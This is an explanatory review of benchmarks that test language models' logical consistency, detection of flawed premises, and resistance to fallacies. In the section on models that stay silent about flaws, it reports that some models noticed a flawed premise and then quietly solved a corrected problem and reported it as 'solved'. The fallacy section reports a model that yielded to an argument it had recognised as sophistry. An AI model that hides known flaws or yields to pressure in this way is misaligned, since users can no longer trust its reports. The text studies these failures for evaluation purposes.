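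The examples below follow the pattern of their questions. The base question is "If the alarm is on, the door is locked. The alarm is on. Is the door locked?" The scores measure how often a model answered both the base question and the reworded one correctly.

| Rewording | Example | GPT-5.4-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | "If the door is not locked, the alarm is not on. The alarm is on. Is the door locked?" | 72.4% | 98.6% |
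| Double negation | "... Is it not the case that the door is not locked?" | 84.6% | 98.0% |
| Negation flip (the answer becomes "No") | "... Is the door not locked?" | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Passive voice | "... Is the door kept locked?" | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The contrapositive of "if *P*, then *Q*" is "if not *Q*, then not *P*", and the two always have the same truth value. A double negation such as "it is not the case that the door is not locked" means the same as "the door is locked". These two kinds of rewording caused most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures, while changes that kept the same logical structure caused very few.

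In tests that Gu and Chen ran in April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it answered all five questions correctly in only 60.3% of the families. o4-mini, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, scored 98.6% on the base questions and 96.9% on whole families. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got between 86% and 90% of the families entirely right.

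Some gap is inevitable because a model can err on any of the five questions. If GPT-5.4-mini had been as accurate on every rewording as on the base questions, and its errors had been independent, it would have got 0.989⁵, or about 95%, of the families entirely right. Gu and Chen found that it got only 60.3% right, which is too low for occasional errors to explain. The model was much worse at some forms of the question than at others. Its success rates on the four rewordings in the table multiply to 57%, close to the observed figure.

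The same calculation predicts 93% for o4-mini, which achieved 96.9%. Its few errors were concentrated in a few families, as they would be if certain problems were hard for it however they were worded. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if every answer is correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to all the equivalent versions would fail without contradicting itself.

The comparison with independent errors matters for other tests too. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, that answered 493 sets of related questions. GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0% of single answers correct and 46.7% of sets consistent. The sets averaged just under four questions, so if a set counted only when every answer was right, independent errors alone would reduce the share of consistent sets to about 49%.

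#### Is a reworded question equally hard?

The contrapositive version takes more reasoning than the base question, although the premises are equivalent. In the base question, the model applies the rule directly. If the alarm is on, the door is locked, and the alarm is on, so the door is locked. The contrapositive version instead says that if the door is not locked, the alarm is off, so the model has to reason backwards from the alarm being on to conclude that the door is locked. Part of GPT-5.4-mini's gap therefore reflects harder reasoning. The gap still matters to someone checking a contract, because drafters do not put every rule in its easiest form.

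Some of the double-negation errors may be misunderstandings of the question. In ordinary English, "Is it not the case that the door is not locked?" can sound like an invitation to agree that the door isn't locked. Someone who thinks it is locked might then reply "No", which Gu and Chen would mark as wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that negated questions in general can nudge a model to agree with the person asking, and uses the more neutral "Is it false that...?" instead.

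The test in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026) avoids much of this difficulty. It uses chains of facts about who is in front of whom. The reworded version replaces "Ana is in front of Ben" with "Ben is behind Ana", changes the names and shuffles the order. GPT-5-mini had similar average scores on the two versions, 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the rewordings, but its answers to matching questions were often inconsistent. It got both versions right in only 54.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.9%. When it had answered the original correctly, it answered the reworded question correctly 78% of the time, compared with 72.0% overall.

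Accuracy was also lower on longer chains. GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs with the shortest chains (length 4) and in 56.8% with the longest (length 1,024).

### What more reasoning changes

Users can set how much GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 reason before answering. Gu and Chen tested both models with reasoning off and then on high. The share of families that GPT-5.4-mini got entirely right rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, and most of its trouble with contrapositives disappeared. With reasoning off, a written instruction to think step by step raised the score by only 1.4 points.

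GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% at both settings, but its scores within categories changed. High reasoning raised its score from 50% to 94% on questions with stacked negations and from 84% to 98% on questions that invite a fallacy, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Without that category, high reasoning would have raised its overall score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

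Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, but the model may instead have applied a stricter reading of "all". In everyday speech, "All the guests are doctors" suggests that there are some guests, but in modern logic the sentence is also true when there are no guests, so it does not imply that any guest is a doctor. A model that followed this convention would have good reason to answer "Cannot be determined" to such a question. Gu and Chen give no examples from this category, so their paper does not show which explanation is right.

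All of these models date from before the summer of 2026. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on a related skill, giving probabilities that are consistent with each other. Suppose a model reads a source's track record and estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also estimates that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if the source is careless. These estimates imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, that the report is true. If the model gives 65% when asked directly, its estimates conflict.

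Potash put each question to the model in a separate conversation, so that it could not adjust one answer to match another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figure implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less coherent. Their mismatches persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again and averaging the answers would not remove them. GLM 5.3's mismatches were as large as Gemini's on average, but they mostly varied with the wording, so averaging would reduce them.

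Models that wrote out more reasoning were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900. The comparison covers only 95 problems and tests probabilities rather than yes-or-no logic, but it suggests that the best current models keep related judgments fairly consistent. Within every model, the direct answer tended to be less accurate where the mismatch was larger. This suggests that users without an answer key can check an answer by asking for the same thing by two routes and distrusting it when the results disagree.

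### When a computer checks every step

Mathematicians can catch logical errors without relying on the person or model that wrote the argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step in a formal proof must be checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

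In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

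Volunteers checked four things. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people ran the code through Lean without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independently written programs checked the proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof, and that a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Programs written by different people are unlikely to share the same bug.

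In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting assumptions hidden in a proof's code could "prove" any theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore checked which assumptions the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The Riemann proof shows that AI can produce an argument in which every step follows, even one far longer than any contract. But Lean's guarantee applies to the finished text, since Lean rejects any step that does not follow and a model can keep trying until one passes. GPT-5.4-mini had one attempt at each of Gu and Chen's questions and nothing to check its answer. The proof therefore does not show that a model will answer two versions of an English question the same way, and failures on such questions are no reason to doubt the proof.

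Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

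A valid proof of the wrong statement is harder to spot. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily assume so.

Translating ordinary documents into logic takes most of the work. A program can then test all the statements together and find conflicts that don't show up when they are compared in pairs. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that translates a model's answers to related questions into logic and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true together. But a solver can test only the translation it is given. Two clauses in a contract may conflict or not depending on whether the "days" in its notice period are calendar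 days or working days, and someone who knows what the parties meant has to settle that first.

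## Noticing bad premises and fallacies without being told to look

In most of the tests so far, the prompt told the model to look for a conflict, but users usually ask for something else. An accountant may want a total without suspecting that the figures are wrong, or a student may want help with the last step of a proof that has an unnoticed error earlier on. The model protects these users only if it points out the error unasked.

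### The same flaw, with and without a warning

The Premise Critique Benchmark (PCBench) measures how much it matters whether a model is told to look for bad premises. Li, Li and colleagues (*Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, 2025) started with mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to competition questions and had GPT-4.1 insert one of four kinds of flaw into each problem.

| Flaw | Example |
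|---|---|
| Contradictory premise | Timothy has three times as many pens as George. Timothy has twice as many pens as George. |
| Contradictory inference | Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn. A skein is 364 yards. Mariah used 182 yards. (A quarter would be 91.) |
| Flawed partial solution | The user's working says that 100 − 60 = 30, and the user asks the model to finish it. |
| Distracting question | A worked solution uses 60% of a tree where the problem says 80%. The user asks only why a later step multiplies by 1.2. |

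Each of the 1,200 problems comes in three versions: the sound original, the flawed version, and the flawed version with an added instruction that begins "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering." A model judge, o3-mini, decided whether each answer pointed out the flaw. A criticism counted even if the tested model then solved the problem.

| Model | Flaws reported unprompted | Flaws reported when told to check |
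|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The 15 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, reported 26% of the flaws on average when they weren't told to look for them and 66% when they were. They did best on directly contradictory premises and worst on flawed partial solutions. They were less likely to report flaws in harder mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reported about 48% of the flaws in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest.

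The unprompted figures somewhat understate how well models handle errors. In one problem, the user's working gave a 20% discount on $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the correct figure, $15, and reached the right total, but this counted as a failure because it didn't mention the mistake. Its answer would be good enough for a customer who only needs the right bill, though not for a student trying to learn. The prompted figures may be too high, because a model told to check for errors might also report them in sound problems, and none of the benchmark's measures counts these false alarms.

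### Newer models object more often

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, did count false alarms. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and one that a single change made physically impossible. For example, the impossible version might ask about a beam under a load that would already have collapsed it. Two independent calculation methods confirmed every answer. The prompt gave no hint that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

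In tests that began in late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Older Claude models did far worse, with Opus 4.8 rejecting seven and Sonnet 5 three. Thirteen of the 14 models seldom rejected a sound problem. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 sound problems and 10 impossible ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

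Models that solved more problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate sound problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. A single run can also be misleading. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 when run again with the same prompts about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or the model's answers vary that much.

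BullshitBench, a set of nonsensical questions, points to a similar improvement. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every developer's models accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. By the end of that year, Claude models were pushing back more than 70% of the time. Three AI models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance, according to Arena, a website that compares AI models. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, objects that this grading rewards blunt refusals as well as detecting nonsense. A model that politely noted the problem and then tried to help could lose points.

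### Small models that reason past a contradiction

Two studies found much worse results with small models that people can download and run themselves. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 such models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. The largest had 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

The first part of the test used chains of "if... then" rules with no contradiction, and the chains grew from 1 step to 128. Most models answered almost perfectly even at 128 steps. Another part used a chain of only five steps but added a statement that conflicted with it. With names in place of the meaningless labels in the real test, a problem would look like this:

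- If Ana comes, Ben comes. If Ben comes, Carla comes. If Carla comes, Dev comes. If Dev comes, Ella comes. If Ella comes, Finn comes.
- Ana comes.
- Carla does not come.
- Does Finn come? Answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

The researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Seven of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning here that they were trained to follow instructions and answer directly. Six of them never gave the correct answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. These seven models usually followed the chain and answered "True". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Adding irrelevant rules to other problems hurt performance much less than the contradiction did.

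A wrong answer here does not prove that a model missed the conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they never explained in the prompt that "Indeterminate" covers conflicting premises. The rules lead to "Finn comes", so "True" is defensible. The instruction-tuned models also had little room to object, since the researchers asked for a one-word final answer and capped these models' replies at 128 tokens.

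Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, use "logic inertia" to mean continuing a deduction after its premises have come into conflict. They tested BERT, an early language model, and two newer small models, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, on yes-or-no questions about sets of facts and rules. All three answered every ordinary question correctly, but all three scored zero when the researchers added a fact that explicitly contradicted the others. Random guessing would score about half, so the models were probably giving the answers that would have been right without the contradiction.

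Bao and colleagues then trained a model to verify the facts before applying any rule, and to stop if they conflicted. It scored 100% on both ordinary and contradictory problems. Simply adding flawed examples to the training data raised the score on contradictory problems to 97%, but left the model at 52.5% on ordinary ones. The first result shows that small models can learn to check premises, at least in problems that closely resemble their training examples.

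Neither study shows that large models fail in the same way. Bao and colleagues report that all the leading models failed their cases on an outside platform, but they give no figures, and engineering results from late 2026 show that the best current models often reject impossible premises without being warned. Size does not fully explain the failures. In PCBench, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reported 24.7% of flaws unprompted, and the 8-billion-parameter version reported 20.6%. Small models also differ greatly from one another. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model built to run on a user's device that answered 69% of questions with a false premise as if the premise were true. Three comparable models did so about 7% to 26% of the time. In larger models, following a chain of reasoning and checking its starting points do seem to be separate skills, as the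 contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 suggests.

### Identifying a fallacy on request

An argument can start from an acceptable premise and still reason badly from it. To test whether models recognize such reasoning, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, built a benchmark called SmartyPat-Bench from 502 posts on a Reddit forum for deliberately absurd science questions. One post asks "Why do meteors always land in craters?", which reverses cause and effect. Another asks whether someone who keeps eating an apple a day will never get a PhD, which takes a proverb about doctors out of context. Two of the researchers labeled each post with one or more of 14 types of fallacy. To measure false alarms, the team mixed the posts with 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages.

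Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 missed almost none of the fallacies, but all of them raised many false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, flagged a sentence advising beginners to start with a flat board because the advice was too general. Reasoning models tended to raise more false alarms than the others, though they were better at choosing the right label. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt about fallacies leads models to assume there must be one. This is the opposite of the main problem in PCBench, where models reported too few errors because they hadn't been asked to look for them.

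Some types of fallacy were much harder to label than others. Averaged over the posts and a second set of computer-generated sentences, the models correctly labeled 82% of false analogies but only 8% of quotations taken out of context. But the posts are jokes, and a model can tell them from ordinary prose without following the logic. A newspaper column with the same fallacies, made in earnest, would be a harder test.

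### Resisting a fallacy in conversation

A model that can label a fallacy may still accept its conclusion. *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth et al., 2023) was an early test in which one model tried to persuade another in a debate. Fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones did, and GPT-4 69% more often. But the topics were controversial, such as whether the school day should be longer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake.

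Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, avoided this problem by using 1,952 factual questions with known answers. Their benchmark, LoFa, covers ten types of fallacy, and each trial has three stages:

1. The model answers a question, such as which element is the most abundant in Earth's crust. The trial continues only if the answer is right (oxygen).
2. The persuader asserts that the answer is wrong, without giving a reason. If the model accepts this, the trial ends.
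3. The persuader presents up to three arguments that all use the same type of fallacy. After each one, the model answers the original question again. The trial ends if it chooses the wrong answer.

The resistance score, LFR@*k*, is the share of eligible trials in which the model has still not given a wrong answer after *k* arguments:

LFR@*k* = eligible trials without a wrong answer after *k* arguments / all eligible trials.

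A trial is eligible if the model passed the first two stages. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and does not accept the bare assertion in 360 of those cases. If it avoids the wrong answer through all three arguments in 270 of the 360, its LFR@3 is 270/360, or 75%. The 100 questions it could not answer do not count against it, so the score separates yielding to an argument from not knowing the fact. "Don't know" counts as resistance, even when the model had given the right answer before. Because of the screening, each model's score depends on a different set of questions, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

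Averaged over the four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 resisted three arguments in 89% of eligible trials, GPT-4 in 84% and GPT-3.5 in 66%. In the Llama 3.1 family, the average rose with size, from 62% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old when Shen and colleagues ran them in mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Equivocation, or switching between senses of a word, was especially effective against Llama. The largest Llama model resisted circular reasoning in 93% of trials but equivocation in only 29%. In one trial, the 70-billion-parameter version correctly answered that Qatar would host the 2022 football World Cup. The persuader then argued that Brazil was the real "host" because of its football culture, its players and finally its broadcasting rights. Llama replied "I see what you're doing here!" and defended the usual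 meaning of the word. Two arguments later, it called the persuader "a master of semantic pivots" and changed its answer to Brazil.

Llama recognized the fallacy but still accepted the argument. A model can also reject a fallacious argument without identifying the flaw, as when it already strongly favors oxygen as the answer and the argument is for silicon. It can label a fallacy by matching a passage to a definition, but to resist one it has to weigh the argument against other information it has, and keep doing so as the conversation continues. Recognizing a fallacy also doesn't settle what the right answer is, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

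Labeling fallacies and resisting them may still be related abilities. DeepSeek-V3 correctly labeled 84% of the equivocations in the Reddit posts and resisted 87% of those in LoFa, while the largest Llama 3.1 model labeled 51% and resisted 29%. But this compares only two models, and the Reddit posts are very different from the texts in LoFa.

LoFa also has a weakness as a test of fallacies because the researchers gave their writing program invented evidence to make the arguments persuasive. One argument cites a nonexistent geologist whose team found that silicon makes up 62% of Earth's crust. If the finding were real, it would be a good reason to reconsider, so a model that gives in may be trusting a false source rather than reasoning badly. The second stage of the trial screens out models that accept a bare assertion, but not those that accept forged evidence. Comparing these results with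 responses to sound arguments built on the same forged facts would distinguish misplaced trust from bad reasoning.

This problem is most serious for appeals to authority. Shen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 defers too readily to authority, based on one set of questions where it resisted only 39% of these arguments. It resisted 71% to 79% on the other three sets. Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step on the first set raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

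### Why a model says nothing

A model that doesn't point out a flaw may have failed to detect it. It may also have detected the flaw but treated the task as an exercise and given the intended answer, or avoided contradicting the user.

Models can often find flaws that they do not report unprompted. In PCBench, o4-mini reported 4% of flaws unprompted and 74% when told to check, so it can find most of them. Similarly, in ContraDoc, GPT-4 could often locate contradictions it had failed to report. But PCBench's added instruction tells models both to look for flaws and to report them, so the improvement does not show whether they had failed to look or had noticed the flaws without reporting them.

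The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. On the problem about Mariah's yarn, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly returned to the conflict between a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, then treated the fraction as a distraction. Its answer gave a total based on the 182 yards and did not mention the conflict. Li and colleagues describe a similar case with o4-mini but do not count how often this happened.

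Output length suggests that it was not rare for a model to notice a flaw without reporting it. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for sound versions and 2,590 for flawed ones. When told to check, it used only 1,014 tokens for the flawed versions, which is consistent with a model struggling with a conflict until it is allowed to report it. GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, wrote only 12% more for flawed problems than for sound ones, so its output gives little sign that it noticed the flaws.

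Yang and Wang counted such cases, using AI raters to classify the replies. In their first round of tests, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 the model solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original "solved". Eight of the 12 came from a group of problems about beams on a bed that can push up but not pull down. In one, the beam's left end should have lifted by 3.49 mm, but the gauge reading was 2.84 mm downward. Ignoring the gauge is a natural way to repair such a problem.

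An engineer reading those replies would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would miss it. PCBench accepts a criticism anywhere in the answer, so it would have credited all 12, and the three models would have scored close to 100%.

Older models failed for other reasons. On the same beam, Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

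Yang and Wang also changed the answer options without telling the models to check anything. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" form | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" form | Sound problems solved, "cannot solve" form | Sound problems solved, "flawed" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
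| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

This supports the idea that Opus 5 was following the task as given. It had stated the flaw in every problem it failed to reject in the first round, and "cannot solve" is a strange label for a problem it could solve after a small correction. For Opus 4.8, the new form probably also prompted checking, since it had stated the flaw in only 8 of its 23 earlier failures. Three of the four models solved fewer sound problems with the new form.

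The evidence for deference to the user is weaker. Models tested on PCBench were least likely to object when the mistake was in the user's own working, but those mistakes were inside a calculation, where they are harder to see. Llama's praise for the persuader in the World Cup debate looks like deference, but the model could also have found the arguments convincing. A better test would present the same flawed working once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, as some tests of moral judgment vary the opinion the user states. If a model criticized only the stranger's version, neither a failure to notice the mistake nor a habit of following the task would explain the difference.

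## Rating objections to philosophical arguments

Some of the fallacy tests used factual questions with known answers. Philosophers don't agree on whether people have free will, or whether utilitarianism (the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall) is correct, so a tester can't mark a model's conclusion on such questions as right or wrong. But a student writing an essay on free will may only want to know whether a particular objection damages the argument.

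Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test around this narrower task in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They assume that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an objection is, especially if they can see the text the objection responds to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism. Bob might object that people's moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the total amount of good is infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the objection about infinity hardly matters, and a reader can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

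### What the experts rated

The 2025 dataset contains 951 objections to 442 positions. The positions come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the objections. The researchers picked some of these because their best model judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder.

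Experts rated each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism |
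| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. In the rubric's example, the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X is false, that chance falls to 50%, a loss of one third, so an objection to X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. If the objection only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6.

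The researchers compare raters on the product of the two scores because how a rater divides a judgment between the scales is often arbitrary. Suppose someone proves that a voting system lacks a property that hardly matters. A rater could call this a strong objection to a minor claim, or a weak objection to the central claim that the system is a good one, but the product should be low either way.

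Under other rules, raters judge the reasons an objection gives. "Most philosophers reject this view" gets no credit for strength because it gives no reason against the view. A remark that a policy "could have other downsides" gets none either, since anyone who proposed the policy would already know that. An objection gets a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes on average.

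### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One item concerns the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that purely factual premises cannot validly lead to a moral conclusion. The item offers an apparent counterexample, reworded slightly here:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

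The argument is valid. Premise 1 describes what is in Aunt Dahlia's mind, and premise 2 appears to describe how accurate her beliefs are. If both are purely factual, the argument has derived an "ought" from an "is".

One objection in the dataset is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word does appear, but only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Similarly, "Tom believes that the Earth is flat" is a claim about Tom, not the Earth's shape. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept premise 1, and so can someone who thinks nothing is morally right or wrong. Premise 1 is therefore not a moral claim, and the objection fails. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

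Another objection targets premise 2. The argument works only if "everything that Aunt Dahlia believes" includes her moral beliefs. Premise 2 then implies that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, and someone who thinks that nothing is right or wrong cannot accept it together with premise 1. If the argument's defender limited premise 2 to her factual beliefs, it would no longer cover her belief about Bertie, and the conclusion would not follow. The same experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

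Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the failed objection 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that premise 1 describes a belief, but then asserted that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes. It did not explain how a report of a moral belief could be a moral claim. Many attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" do hide a moral premise, so the objection resembles a familiar one that is often correct.

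Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest errors and describe it as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Adding a few examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

### Comparing a model with the experts

The researchers mainly score a model by whether it puts objections to the same position in the same order as Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of them. For two objections that Cooper rated *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *r*₁ higher, the model's loss is

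- 0 if it also rates the first objection higher,
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it rates the second higher,
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 if it rates them equally.

The researchers average the losses over all pairs for each position, then over all positions. The resulting weighted pairwise ranking error penalises a model more for reversing a large difference than a small one. Suppose an expert rates objections A, B and C at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5.

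| Pair | Expert's difference | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | Same | 0 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Same | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | Reversed | 0.3 |

The model's error for this position is 0.3/3, or 0.10. Random ratings would reverse half the pairs on average, so their expected error is (0.25 + 0.4 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.27.

The next table gives some of the 2025 results, which cover 856 pairs of objections to 255 positions.

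| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random ratings. The top three models were too close to separate, given margins of error of about 0.02, but all three were clearly better than GPT-4o. Models that did well on other benchmarks generally did well here too. Cooper and colleagues had thought they might not, because training a model to please users could make it a worse judge of arguments.

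A good ranking can hide poor ratings. If Opus 4 had given the successful objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.95, its ranking of the pair would have been perfect, despite the 0.9 it gave to a worthless objection. The researchers therefore also use a weighted loss, which compares the ratings directly. If Δ is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the expert's, then

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue.

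When the expert finds an objection too unclear to assess, only the clarity and overall ratings count, and they count equally. Cooper gave the failed objection 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness, and agreed with Opus 4 on every other rating. Opus 4's loss was therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73. Its average loss over the whole dataset was 0.242, and GPT-5's was 0.211.

#### Extra reasoning hardly helped

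Cooper and colleagues also compared models with and without extended reasoning, or "thinking". Thinking lowered the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the other differences were also small compared with the margins of error. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy.

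Reasoning may still help models judge arguments. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more of it. In a later small test, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared ratings given after reasoning with immediate ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 with reasoning and 0.065 without. The smaller Qwen 3.6-27B had errors of 0.100 and 0.108. Both of Opus 4.8's errors are below GPT-5's 0.080 from 2025, but the two tests may not have used the same objections.

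### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined a larger version of the dataset with two other tests. The lead researchers were by then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They want to improve models' reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can settle, because much research on the risks of AI depends on such reasoning. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) opposes this aim, arguing that current AI systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

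| Part | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates objections | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions | 100 |

A score of 0 on the index corresponds to random guessing. No model should be able to reach 100, because even a perfect judge would not reproduce the random variation in people's ratings. Given the estimated ceilings, the best achievable score is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

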